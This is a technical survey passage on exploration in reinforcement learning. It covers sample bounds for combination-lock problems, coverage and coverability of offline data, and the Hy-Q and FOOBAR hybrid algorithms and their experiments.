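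Henaff used a lock with four actions, in which the environment flips the effect of an action 10% of the time. With a reward only at the end, Neural-E3 and deep Q-learning both did well, though deep Q-learning often needed more samples. In locks of this design, two of the four actions keep the learner on the path, so undirected exploration has a much better chance than when only one action in ten is correct. Once Henaff added small rewards for falling off the path, only Neural-E3 found the best return at the longer horizons. Neural-E3 also solved Mountain Car in under 300 episodes, while deep Q-learning needed about 1,200 and the agent with an RND bonus began to collect reward only after 10,000.

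### What the guarantees cost

Zhang and colleagues compare the sample bounds of several algorithms for problems with rich observations. The table below gives the main factor in each bound, without constants and logarithms, for a lock with $H = 100$, $A = 10$, $Z = 3$ hidden states per step and a permitted shortfall of $\epsilon = 1/2$. For HOMER, it uses the largest term in the original theorem, where $\eta$ is the smallest $\eta(s)$ of any state, here 1/2.

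| Algorithm | Main factor | Value on this lock | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | $Z^3H^3A^2/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ | Computationally intractable, even with few states |
| HOMER | $Z^5H^4A/\eta^2$ | $10^{12}$ | Every state must be reasonably easy to reach |
| REP-UCB | $Z^4H^5A^2/\epsilon^2$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | Must model how states produce observations |
| BRIEE | $Z^8H^9A^{14}/\epsilon^4$ | $10^{37}$ | The loosest bound of the four |

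All four numbers are far smaller than $10^{100}$, but a simulator that runs a million episodes a second would still need more than $10^{23}$ years to reach the last one. The bounds also predict practical performance poorly. HOMER solved this lock within 10 million episodes, and BRIEE needed fewer than HOMER although its bound is $10^{25}$ times larger. The bounds do show that the number of episodes need not grow exponentially with the horizon.

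The assumptions may be a more serious limitation than the exponents. HOMER and BRIEE both require that each observation reveal its hidden state and that the class of candidate decoders contain a correct one. HOMER's guarantee also has a term that grows as $1/\eta^3$. A single state that even the best policy reaches only once in a thousand episodes on average raises that term from 8 to a billion, even if the state has nothing to do with the reward.

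HOMER also requires a lot of computation. Without shortcuts, it trains a separate policy for each label at each step, and builds each policy backwards one action at a time. With three labels per step, this means nearly 15,000 supervised learning problems on the hundred-step lock. Misra and colleagues avoided much of this work by first checking whether an existing policy could reach the new label with one more action.

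### Learning with only a policy class

Every method so far uses knowledge beyond a list of candidate policies. The optimistic learner recognises states, HOMER and BRIEE search through decoders, and Neural-E3 searches through models. Gene Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies what a learner can do with only a policy class. The learner must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may not contain an optimal policy for the task.

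The contextual lock described earlier, in which observations are randomly assigned to the good or the dead chain, shows why this is hard. Suppose there are two actions, a class of $2^H$ policies (one for each code), and so many possible observations at each step that the learner almost never sees one twice. The transitions then reveal almost nothing about the code, so the learner can learn only from the last reward. It has to test $2^H$ codes, as in the hidden-state lock, even though each observation fully determines the state.

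HOMER's guarantee is consistent with this, because its sample bound includes the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. There are $2^M$ ways to divide $M$ observations between two chains. If the decoder class includes all of them, the logarithm of its size is proportional to $M$, so the bound grows with the number of observations. In the diabolical lock, a simple rule separates the states, so a much smaller class is enough.

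The thesis measures a policy class by its spanning capacity, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic MDP. The class of all codes has spanning capacity $2^H$, because in a tree each code ends on its own branch. Spanning capacity determines how many samples a learner needs in the worst case if it can restart a simulator in states it has already visited. When the learner can only run ordinary episodes, even a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficient learning.

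Li also proves that an easy environment may not help an algorithm that has only a policy class. In one construction, a single distribution over states covers, to within a constant factor, the states that any policy in the class visits. Yet any such algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a simulator. Methods that also have a suitable class of value functions can exploit such a distribution. The theorem makes precise the common belief that policy learning methods cannot explore, and it holds however the algorithm chooses its actions.

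Directed exploration has another drawback that sample counts don't measure, which is that it deliberately sends the learner to unfamiliar states. The optimistic learner spent three of its five episodes among dead states, and for a physical robot each of those might be a crash. Often, though, data from the states that matter already exists, perhaps in an older controller's logs or in human demonstrations. HOMER and PC-PG use elaborate procedures to gather data from the states that a good policy visits. If recorded data already includes those states, a learner may be able to skip some or all of that work, depending on how often they appear.

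## Coverage: how recorded data replaces exploration, and who can supply it

Recorded data can stand in for exploration only if it contains the situations that a good policy meets. Coverage measures this by comparing two frequencies. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the share of the data for step $h$ that has state $s$ and action $a$, and let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the occupancy of policy $\pi$, counted for state and action together. The coverage of $\pi$ is the largest ratio of the two:

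$$C^\pi(\mu) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

If the coverage is 20, a state and action that the policy meets in every episode make up at least a twentieth of the data for that step. Smaller values are better, and the lowest possible value is 1, which a policy's own data achieves. The value is infinite if the data lacks any state and action that the policy ever meets. Because the maximum runs over steps as well as states and actions, missing the data for one step out of a hundred makes the value infinite, just as having no data would.

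Single-policy coverage applies the formula to one policy, usually the best one. All-policy coverage takes the largest value over every policy the learner might choose. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses the game of Go to explain why all-policy coverage requires so much data. Some policy can reach almost any position, so the data has to contain almost every position, and the amount needed grows with the size of the state space. Covering one good policy requires only the positions that arise when that policy plays. Neither definition requires admissibility, the separate condition that some policy could have produced the data.

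### Coverage on the lock

Take the standard lock with 100 steps and ten actions. Someone who knows the code records episodes on it, but with probability $\varepsilon = 1/H = 0.01$ they draw an action at random instead of taking the right one. The random draw is right one time in ten, so each action is right with probability 0.991, and an episode stays on the path to the end with probability

$$0.991^{100} \approx 0.405$$

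The best policy gets there every time, so the ratio at the last step is $1/0.405$, or about 2.5. The ratios at earlier steps are smaller, so the best policy's coverage is about 2.5. Ten such episodes have a more than 99% chance of including at least one complete success.

The table compares this dataset with some others for the same lock.

| Data | Coverage of the best policy | All-policy coverage |
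|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | $10^{100}$ | $10^{100}$ |
| Best policy, no random actions | 1 | Infinite |
| Best policy, 1% random actions | 2.5 | 111,000 |
| Good states only, random actions | 10 | Infinite |
| Good and dead states equally often, random actions | 20 | 20 |

The 111,000 comes from step 2. Only 0.9% of the recorded episodes are in the dead state by then, and if the person recording has a favourite action there, each other action appears in only 0.1% of those episodes. The data therefore gives very poor coverage of a policy that fails at the first step and then takes one of those other actions. This does no harm if the goal is only to open the lock, but an algorithm whose guarantee relies on all-policy coverage needs far more of this data.

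### Coverability belongs to the environment

The last row of the table is the best that any dataset can do for all policies at once. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call this best achievable value the coverability of the environment, and they prove that it equals a sum that is often easy to work out:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_\mu \max_\pi C^\pi(\mu) = \max_h \sum_{s,a} \max_\pi d^\pi_h(s,a)$$

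The sum takes the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state-action pair at a given step, and adds these up over all pairs. From step 2 onwards, the lock has two states with $A$ actions each, and some policy reaches each of these $2A$ pairs with certainty. Coverability is therefore $2A$, or 20 with ten actions, however long the lock is. In the tree with two actions and ten steps, some policy reaches each of the 1,024 final choices with certainty, so coverability is 1,024, compared with 4 for a lock of the same size.

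Rich observations do not raise the figure. In the diabolical lock, the learner never sees the same observation twice, but the figure is still $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) \times 10 = 20$, because a policy can reach each of the two good states at most half the time and the dead state all the time. Xie and colleagues prove that the figure stays the same whenever the observations identify the hidden state.

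Coverage is a property of a dataset, whereas an environment has its coverability whether or not anyone has recorded anything. Low coverability already helps an online learner with no data. Xie and colleagues analyse GOLF, an algorithm that keeps every candidate value function consistent with its experience so far and follows the one that promises the highest return. Its total loss over $T$ episodes grows at most as

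$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\log|\mathcal{F}|}$$

up to further logarithms, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates. GOLF never looks for the ideal data distribution. If one distribution covers every policy, the policies must overlap a good deal in the states they visit, and this limits how often a new policy can take the learner somewhere unfamiliar. The result needs Bellman completeness, the condition that one step of the value recursion never leads out of the candidate class. GOLF also has a practical drawback, which Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, point out: algorithms that maintain such a set of candidates are usually not computationally efficient.

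The same trick fails for single-policy coverage. In every MDP, including both the tree and the lock, the best policy's own data covers that policy with a value of 1. The existence of such data in principle therefore doesn't make any problem easier to explore, and the learner has to be given the data.

### Learning backwards from recorded states

Suppose the learner does have data with good coverage, and can also start an episode in any state it contains. It can then solve the lock from the end. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues published in 2003, works in this way:

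1. Start in states recorded at step $H$, try actions there, and learn which one earns the most.
2. Start in states recorded at step $H-1$, try one action, and then follow the policy already learned for step $H$. Learn which first action gives the highest return.
3. Continue in the same way back to step 1.

The learner has to guess only one action at a time because it already has a policy for the rest of the episode. This replaces one search over $10^{100}$ codes with a hundred searches over ten actions each. With the 2.5-coverage data, a state recorded at step $h$ is good with probability $0.991^{h-1}$, and a random action in a good state is right one time in ten. Finding the right action takes ten tries on average at step 1 and about 24 at step 100, and the whole lock takes about 1,600.

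This method ignores the recorded actions and rewards. A list of the states someone passed through while opening the lock is enough, even if it also contains many dead states.

Coverage also controls how much small mistakes cost. Let $e_h$ be the average loss from the learned action at step $h$, compared with the best action available there, over the states in the data. Then

$$V^\star - V^\pi \le C \sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h$$

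where $C$ is the coverage of the best policy, counting states only. The shortfall is at most the sum of these losses over the states that the best policy visits, and it visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the data contains it. With $C = 2.5$ and 100 steps, the average loss per step has to be below 0.0004 to guarantee a total shortfall under 0.1.

The weak point is the assumption about starting states. To try an action in $g_{100}$, the learner has to be in $g_{100}$. Reset access means it can start the environment in any state it chooses, while trace access means every episode starts from the initial state. A simulator that can save and reload its state provides reset access, but a hospital does not. Song and colleagues regard a good reset distribution as a strong requirement, often equivalent to having a detailed simulation. With trace access alone, the learner can see from the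 data what $g_{100}$ looks like, but it still has to take 99 correct actions in a row to get there.

If the data includes actions and the environment is deterministic, the learner can still reach $g_{100}$ without any reset by replaying the first 99 actions of a successful episode. This fails when transitions are random, as they are in the diabolical lock.

### Hybrid Q-learning

Hybrid Q-learning, or Hy-Q, is the algorithm that Song and colleagues designed for a learner with offline data and trace access. It keeps an estimate $f_h$ of $Q^\star_h$ for each step and repeats two operations. It runs the greedy policy for its current estimates from the initial state and adds the resulting transitions to its online data. Then it refits the estimates, from the last step to the first, to the offline and online data together:

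$$f_h \leftarrow \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big(f(s,a) - r - \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)^2$$

A single pass propagates the final reward back to the start. Hy-Q has no exploration bonus. For problems with rich observations, it changes its data collection in one way, by following the greedy policy up to some step, taking one uniformly random action there and recording what happens.

Suppose the offline data for the lock contains only random actions taken in good states. The first refit works backward from $g_H$, learning that the right action there earns 1, then that the right action in $g_{H-1}$ leads to a state worth 1, and so on back to $g_1$. It cannot learn the value of a dead state, because the data contains no actions taken in one. A table would leave those values at zero. A neural network still outputs an estimate, and if that estimate is too high, the greedy policy chooses actions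 that lead to the dead chain. A purely offline learner could not correct this error, but Hy-Q follows the policy into the dead states, records that they earn nothing, and lowers the estimates at a later refit.

The proof follows the same logic. Let $\pi^e$ be any policy that the offline data covers, $\pi_f$ the learner's greedy policy, and $\hat V = \max_a f_1(s_1,a)$ the learner's estimate for the initial state. The learner's shortfall splits into two parts:

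$$V^{\pi^e} - V^{\pi_f} = \big(V^{\pi^e} - \hat V\big) + \big(\hat V - V^{\pi_f}\big)$$

The first part is large only if the estimates undervalue $\pi^e$, which requires them to be wrong about transitions that $\pi^e$ visits, and the offline data contains those transitions. The second part is large only if the estimates overvalue the learner's own policy, and running that policy then produces the transitions that the estimates get wrong. So the learner either does about as well as every policy the data covers or collects data that corrects the estimates.

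The total number of samples, offline and online, is at most of order

$$\frac{C^2\, V_{\max}^2\, H^3\, d\, \log|\mathcal{F}|}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, and $d$, the bilinear rank, limits how often the learner's own policies can surprise it. Song and colleagues define $C$ through prediction errors instead of frequencies, and its square is never larger than the coverage used here, so the bound grows at most in proportion to coverage. The guarantee again assumes Bellman completeness. With rich observations, the bound has another factor of $A$.

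Even with offline data, the bound still depends on the environment through $d$. Liu and colleagues show that a coverability-style condition can replace $d$. Offline data also does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed, and Song and colleagues cite an earlier result that it brings no statistical improvement in tabular problems. They emphasize computation more. Hy-Q only has to solve least-squares regressions, and in 2023 they knew of no purely online or purely offline method that was computationally efficient under the same assumptions.

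The proof implies that offline data must remain a substantial share of the training data throughout. If the learner trains on it first and then switches to online learning, the recorded transitions' share of the total shrinks toward zero, and the learner's estimates can become inconsistent with those transitions.

### The lock experiment

Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on the diabolical lock with 100 steps and ten actions. They made two offline datasets from the best policy, which they knew because they had built the lock.

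The first contains full episodes in which the policy takes a random action 1% of the time, as in the 2.5 example, and a completely random action at step 50. Nine out of ten episodes that reach step 50 leave the path there, so only about 4% of all episodes complete the code, and coverage rises from 2.5 to about 24.

Each sample in the second dataset records a random action taken in a state that the best policy visits at a randomly chosen step. This data has a coverage of 10, which is better than 24. It is still harder to use, because the recorded actions don't show which one is right, and the learner has to work that out from where they lead.

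Hy-Q solved the lock with either dataset, using 500,000 offline samples and at most 25 million online ones. BRIEE, the best earlier method on this lock, needed five to ten times as many samples in total.

Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action, failed on both datasets because the first offers nothing to imitate at step 50 and the second offers nothing at any step.

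The purely offline baseline was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. It solved the lock with the first dataset, using about as many samples as Hy-Q used in total. It failed with the second dataset because all ten actions are equally common there, so the correction treats them all alike and CQL reduces to ordinary fitted Q-learning, with no reliable estimates for the dead states. This is a fairly strong negative result, because Song and colleagues tuned CQL's settings with online samples and reported the best point in its training, advantages that a real offline learner would not have.

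The evidence is limited to five runs per method on an artificial problem, with a network designed to compress each observation into one of three states, but it supports the theory's main point. With data that covered the path, a learner without an exploration bonus opened a lock that uniform play would never open.

### Recording data without knowing the code

Often nobody knows the code, and where experiments are risky, the people responsible may insist on approving a fixed data-collection policy beforehand. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data such a policy has to collect. They assume that someone chooses the logging policy without knowing the MDP and does not change it during collection. To find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best return with a fixed level of confidence, any algorithm then needs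 at least on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case. (Here $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the result and has nothing to do with random actions.)

The proof uses a lock built to defeat the logging policy. In every state, the correct action is the one the policy takes least often, which has probability at most $1/A$. The logging policy therefore completes the code with probability at most $A^{-H}$ per episode.

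Two copies of this lock can differ only in the final reward, which is noisy and averages $+2\epsilon$ in one copy and $-2\epsilon$ in the other. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best has to open the lock at least half the time in the first copy and no more than half the time in the second. The learner therefore has to determine which copy it has, and only observations of the final reward can distinguish the two. Because the reward is noisy, this takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ observations, each of which requires $A^H$ episodes on average.

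For a ten-step lock with two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 20,600 episodes. For the lock with 100 steps and ten actions, the minimum is about $2 \times 10^{101}$. These bounds hold even if the learner has unlimited computing power and is told that it faces one of these two locks. The number of states affects the bound only because a lock has to fit into the state space. With $S$ states, a lock can have at most $S-1$ good states and one dead state, so the exponent stops growing once the horizon exceeds $S-1$.

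Without prior knowledge of the environment, the best logging policy is to choose actions uniformly at random. Suppose a policy instead takes one of two actions 60% of the time in every state. If the code consists of the other action throughout, the policy completes ten steps with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about once in 9,500 episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for uniform play. Xiao and colleagues show that any departure from uniform play makes the worst case worse. Uniform play agrees with any given policy for $H$ steps with probability $A^{-H}$, so its coverage value is at most $A^H$ for every policy. Their upper bound shows that a learner that estimates transition probabilities from counts in uniform data and plans with them needs no more episodes than the lower bound requires, apart from polynomial factors.

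Xiao and colleagues prove that recording a policy that is already good does not help in general. Even when the logging policy is within $2\epsilon$ of the best return in every environment under consideration, halving that shortfall still takes exponentially many episodes. In their lock, a policy that never gets past the first step is nearly optimal, because the reward it misses would add only $2\epsilon$ to its return.

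The same thing can happen with larger rewards. Suppose the first state also offers a safe exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.8, while opening the lock gives a reward of 1. A policy that always takes the exit gets 80% of the best return, but its data contains nothing about the lock. The person who knows the code but takes 1% random actions gets only about 40% of the best return on the ordinary lock, yet their data is far more useful. The logging policy needs to reach the missing reward, and its own return is a poor guide to whether it does.

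The number of samples needed is exponential because the data is collected in episodes, not merely because the collection plan is fixed in advance. Che distinguishes data that a policy gathers in complete episodes from data drawn independently from a fixed distribution over states and actions, which need not be reachable one after another. With the second kind, the number of samples needed is polynomial in $S$, $A$ and the horizon. On the hundred-step lock, a fixed plan that tries each of the 1,990 state-action pairs once would be enough. But Xiao and colleagues find it hard to imagine realistic uses for this sampling outside a simulator, because it amounts to reset access.

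### What a producer of data has to know

The theorem and the Hy-Q experiment are consistent, because Xiao and colleagues assume the logging policy is chosen without knowledge of the environment, and the data for Hy-Q came from someone who knew the code. If Song and colleagues had recorded uniformly random play instead, coverage would have been about $10^{100}$ and their guarantee would have been useless. For the data to have good coverage, whoever produces it has to solve the exploration problem in place of the learner.

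The comparison with BRIEE, which started with no recorded data, counts the samples that Hy-Q used but not those needed to find the best policy in the first place. Xiao and colleagues make a similar complaint about offline learning benchmarks, where promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy. They call this unrealistic and worry that it steers researchers towards algorithms that exploit it. Their criticism seems too harsh for tasks that people already do well, such as driving, but fair for tasks that nobody has yet solved.

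The producer does not have to be perfect, but the standard rises with the horizon. If a producer takes the right action with probability $q$ at every step, independently, coverage on the lock is $q^{-H}$:

| Right actions per step | Coverage at 10 steps | Coverage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 170 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 50% | 1,024 | $10^{30}$ |

A producer who picks the right action 90% of the time provides excellent data for a short lock but mediocre data for a long one. To keep coverage constant as the lock gets longer, the error rate has to fall in proportion to $1/H$, so the experiment's choice of $\varepsilon = 1/H$ is very favourable. If 10% of actions had been random regardless of $H$, coverage at 100 steps would have been about 12,500.

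Diluting good data with bad does much less harm. If one recorded episode in a thousand comes from a perfect expert and the rest from uniform play, the coverage of the best policy is about 1,000 at any horizon. Errors within an episode multiply from step to step, whereas useless episodes only reduce the fraction of good ones. A large archive with a few complete successes can therefore be more useful than a small one in which every episode is fairly good.

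Song and colleagues found something similar in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They mixed transitions from a strong policy and a random one, with the strong policy's share as low as half. Behaviour cloning did reasonably well when that share was high but failed on the even mixture. DQfD, an earlier hybrid method that pushes the learner to imitate the recorded actions, also failed on the even mixture, while Hy-Q still did well. With 100,000 offline samples, Hy-Q learned about ten times faster than an online learner with the RND bonus for unfamiliar observations.

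Song and colleagues trained the strong policy in that experiment with the RND bonus until it scored about 6,400 points, then recorded it. Directed exploration had therefore already found the way through the game, and the tenfold saving doesn't count the training that required. The saving is real for later learners that reuse the data.

Experts, successful older controllers and demonstrators like those Whitehead's learners watched can all supply coverage because they have already solved enough of the problem. A producer who starts out ignorant can also supply it, but only by changing the policy as results come in. On a hundred-step lock with ten actions, a single revision halfway along the lock lets the producer search for the first 50 actions, keep them, and then search for the rest. This takes on the order of $10^{50}$ episodes instead of $10^{100}$, still far too many to run. A producer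 who revises the policy after every step builds a policy cover in about 2,000 episodes. Following that cover and taking a random action at the end produces data with an all-policy coverage of 20, the lowest possible for any data on this lock.

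## Data no policy could have produced

When someone records complete episodes, the data has a property that coverage does not measure: some policy would meet the recorded situations in the same proportions. Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, call data admissible if there is a single policy $\pi$ with

$$\mu_h(s,a) = d^\pi_h(s,a) \quad \text{for every step } h \text{, state } s \text{ and action } a$$

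Data pooled from several people's whole episodes is still admissible, because one policy can reproduce the pool by taking each action in each state as often as the pool does. If half the episodes come from an expert and half from someone who always fails at the first step, a policy that fails at the first step half the time and otherwise acts like the expert gives the same proportions.

On the standard lock, no action leads out of the dead chain, so under any policy the share of good states never rises from one step to the next. If a dataset lists only states, some policy could have produced it if and only if it meets this condition. For example, if the share falls from 60% at one step to 45% at the next, a policy that takes the right action three times in four would match the data.

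Filtering can break admissibility. The robot from the background section gets through the door half the time. If someone keeps only the episodes in which the door opened at the first attempt, the robot is in the room at step 2 in all of the data, but no policy can get it there in more than half of its episodes. Filtering on something the policy controls keeps the data admissible. On the deterministic lock, for example, the successful episodes are exactly those the best policy would produce.

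Augmentation, which adds altered copies of recorded states, can also make a dataset inadmissible, meaning that no policy could have produced it. For example, mirroring a photograph of a kitchen creates a state that the robot will never encounter. Merging whole episodes is harmless, but if the first 50 steps of a lock dataset come from a novice and the last 50 from an expert, the share of good states jumps at step 51, which no policy could cause. Song, Bagnell and Singh think that most offline datasets are admissible in practice, and name filtering, augmentation and other perturbations as the likely exceptions.

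One dataset from the previous section was inadmissible, meaning that no policy could have produced it. It paired random actions with good states at every step of the hundred-step lock. Nine in ten of those actions lead to a dead state, yet the data for the next step contained no dead states. Hy-Q still solved the problem because it learns from single transitions, and each transition was genuine. Admissibility matters more to a learner that has no transitions and uses the data to decide which states to reach.

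### Learning from states alone

Many large behaviour datasets consist of video, which shows states but not actions. Labelling the actions would not help much, because a robot cannot copy the movements of a human hand directly, and different robots have different actions.

Song, Bagnell and Singh therefore study a learner whose offline data is a collection of states for each step, without actions or rewards. States from different steps need not come from the same episode. The learner can also interact with the environment, and it must do about as well as the best policy that the data covers.

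With reset access, backward learning already solves this problem. With trace access, the learner has no recorded actions to replay, so it needs another way to reach the recorded states. Song, Bagnell and Singh learn a policy that visits the recorded states in the right proportions and run it wherever backward learning would use a reset. They call the algorithm FOOBAR, for "forward observation-matching backward reinforcement learning".

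The forward pass adapts an earlier imitation method called FAIL and works from the first step to the last:

1. Follow the policies already learned for the earlier steps, take one uniformly random action, and record the next state.
2. Find a one-step policy under which the next states resemble the data.
3. Fix that policy and move on to the next step.

To measure resemblance, the learner uses discriminators, functions $g$ that give each state a score. Let $s_n, a_n, s'_n$ be the transitions it has just collected and $\tilde s_n$ the states in the data for the next step. It chooses $\pi_h$ to minimise

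$$\max_{g}\;\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,\pi_h(a_n \mid s_n)\,g(s'_n)\;-\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(\tilde s_n)\right)$$

The factor $A\,\pi_h(a_n \mid s_n)$ corrects for the random actions. With ten actions and a policy that always takes a particular one, transitions with that action get ten times their normal weight and the rest get zero.

Suppose 99% of the recorded states at step 2 of a lock are good, and a discriminator assigns 1 to dead states and 0 to good ones. If a policy often takes a wrong first action, its states at step 2 will have a much higher average score than the recorded states. The policy can remove this difference only by taking the right first action about 99% of the time. The learner thus finds the first action of the code without seeing a reward or a recorded action.

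If $g$ can be any bounded function, the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, which is hopeless for camera images. FOOBAR uses a much smaller set of discriminators:

$$g(s) = \max_a f(s,a) - f(s,a')$$

Here $f$ is any candidate action-value function and $a'$ any action, so $g(s)$ is the loss, according to $f$, from taking $a'$ instead of the best action. The error bound for backward learning is a sum of such losses, averaged over the states in the data. The forward policy's states therefore need to match the data only on these averages.

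The backward pass is ordinary backward learning, except that the learner reaches step $h$ by following the forward policy for $h-1$ steps instead of resetting. The learner estimates each action's return by least squares and picks the action with the highest estimate.

The final policy can be much better than the forward policy. If half the recorded episodes are failures, the forward policy learns to fail half the time. It still reaches good states at every step in the other half of its episodes, and the backward pass can learn the right actions in those states.

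### The guarantee and the hundred-step lock

Let $C$ be the coverage of some comparison policy, counting states only. FOOBAR comes within $\epsilon$ of that policy's return, with high probability, after a number of forward samples of order

$$\frac{C^2 H^5 A \log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. The backward pass needs the same number without the factor $|\Pi|$, and so does backward learning with real resets. If the two classes are of similar size, replacing resets with a learned policy multiplies the number of samples by only a constant.

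FOOBAR's bound does not depend on the number of states or on the bilinear rank $d$ that appears in Hy-Q's bound. In exchange, FOOBAR needs data that its discriminators cannot distinguish from admissible data. It also needs a richer class of value functions. Hy-Q's class must contain $Q^\star$, while FOOBAR's must contain the action-value function of every deterministic policy, though the proof uses only some of them. Both methods need a version of Bellman completeness.

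Song, Bagnell and Singh tested FOOBAR on the diabolical lock with 100 steps and ten actions. They collected data by running the best policy with 1% random actions, and kept 2,000 states per step. As in the earlier example, the coverage is 2.5. FOOBAR opened the lock with 2,000 forward and 5,000 backward samples per step, or 700,000 in total. For $\epsilon = 1/2$, the formula above gives $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ samples, even without the logarithm.

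Hy-Q, which also saw the actions and rewards, needed only somewhat fewer samples, so losing them made little difference on this lock. BRIEE, which had no recorded data, needed far more. However, the implementation compared states using maximum mean discrepancy, a general-purpose measure, instead of the theory's value-based discriminators, so the result is better evidence for the two passes than for the discriminators.

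The second test was a simulated robot hand that has to hammer a nail into a board, with a 26-dimensional action and a success signal only when the nail is fully in. The forward pass used ten times as many samples as the backward pass and drove the nail in only about 10% of the time, compared with 80% in the recordings. When it failed, the hammer typically hit the nail but did not push it all the way in. The backward pass still learned the task, only slightly more slowly than RLPD, a hybrid method that trains on the recorded actions and rewards.

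### A dataset that takes exponentially long to reproduce

Song, Bagnell and Singh give two examples of what can go wrong when data is inadmissible. The first is a binary tree with deterministic moves. At each level the data contains two states, one on the best path and one decoy in the other half of the tree. From the fourth level down, each decoy lies on a different branch from the one before it. The best path makes up half of the data at every level, so its coverage is 2. No policy could have produced this data, because the policy would have to jump between branches.

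To match the recorded data at the last level, a learner has to find the decoy leaf, and the decoys higher up don't help locate it. In a ten-step tree, the other half of the tree has 512 leaves, so the search takes about 256 episodes on average. In a fifty-step tree, it takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ episodes. Until the learner finds the leaf, its data lacks half of what the recorded data contains at that level.

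Finding a good policy is a different task from reproducing the data, though, and in this tree it is easy even with trace access. The learner can try both actions in the start state, keep the ones that lead to recorded states, and repeat this at each level. The best path stays within the recorded states, so this search never discards it. Each level has at most two recorded states with two actions each, so the learner needs at most 38 episodes for the ten-step tree. A learner with resets that tries both actions in every recorded state also needs 38 trials.

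A perfect forward pass would also do well here. It would first send half of its episodes down each side. Once it could no longer reach the decoys, it would best match the data by keeping the first half on the best path, whose states are the only recorded ones it could still visit. The forward policy would then cover the best path with a value of 2, and the backward pass could learn the rest.

Song, Bagnell and Singh acknowledge that their examples are not information-theoretic lower bounds. Such a bound would apply to every algorithm that searches for a good policy, whereas the tree is a problem only for algorithms that must reproduce the whole dataset.

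### When the closest match takes the wrong action

The second example is one step long. The learner chooses between two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each of which leads at random to one of three states. The best policy takes $a_2$, because the reward lies beyond $s_3$. The distance in the table is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences from the data.

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Distance from the data |
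|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Always $a_2$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| $a_2$ with probability 2/19 | 0.85 | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.089 |

The data covers the best policy with a value of $0.90/0.05 = 18$. The data is inadmissible because only a policy that always takes $a_2$ reaches $s_3$ 10% of the time, and that policy never reaches $s_1$.

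Of the two deterministic policies, the one that chooses $a_1$ is much closer to the data. If the forward pass selects that policy, it never visits $s_3$, so the backward pass learns nothing about the reward. A learner with resets avoids this problem because it can start in $s_3$ one time in ten.

The closest policy fails to cover the best one only if policies must be deterministic. Song, Bagnell and Singh conclude that it never does, but their definition allows random actions. If the learner takes $a_2$ with probability $q$, the distance is $0.1 - 0.1q$ up to $q = 2/19$ and $0.85q$ after that. The distance is therefore smallest at $q = 2/19$, the last row of the table, where it is about 0.089. This policy reaches $s_3$ once in 95 episodes and covers the best policy with a value of 9.5, which is better than the data's 18.

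In this example, a forward pass could still easily select $a_1$ by mistake, because the mixed policy is closer than $a_1$ by only 0.011, and the share of $s_3$ in a sample of 2,000 recorded states is typically off by about 0.007. Even a perfect forward pass would make $s_3$ about ten times rarer than it is in the data.

### Two inadmissible datasets on a ten-step lock

Song, Bagnell and Singh built two datasets for a ten-step diabolical lock to see how much inadmissibility matters in practice. In the one they call benign, the share of good states rises with each action, which no policy can produce. Good states make up 15% of the data after the first action, 20% after the second, 30% after the third and so on.

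In the adversarial dataset, the states have the same shares, but the lock now includes the one-step example near its start. The right action there leads to the state that continues the path only 10% of the time. Otherwise it leads to a state from which the learner soon falls off the path, so even the best policy opens this lock in only one episode in ten.

The table gives the median success rate over ten runs as a fraction of the best policy's rate.

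| Dataset | Forward policy alone | FOOBAR | Backward learning with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

(The 1.1 is possible because the measured success rate varies by chance.)

A perfect forward pass would keep 15% of its episodes on the path to the end, which explains the forward policy's 12% on the benign data. The policy can match the first 15% by taking the right first action 15% of the time. After that, the data always contains more good states than the policy can supply, so the policy gets closest to the data by taking the right action every time. The part of the data that no policy could have produced therefore pushes the policy towards the code.

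On the adversarial data, matching pushes the policy the other way. The small number of useful samples may explain the failure. The network that chose the actions could randomise, which rules out the deterministic-policy assumption as the cause. The backward pass had 4,000 samples per step. With the ideal mixed policy, about 42 of those would start in the right state after the one-step trap, and about four of the 42 would include the right one of the ten actions. A learner that resets to recorded states would get about 400 samples in the right state, about 40 of them with the right action.

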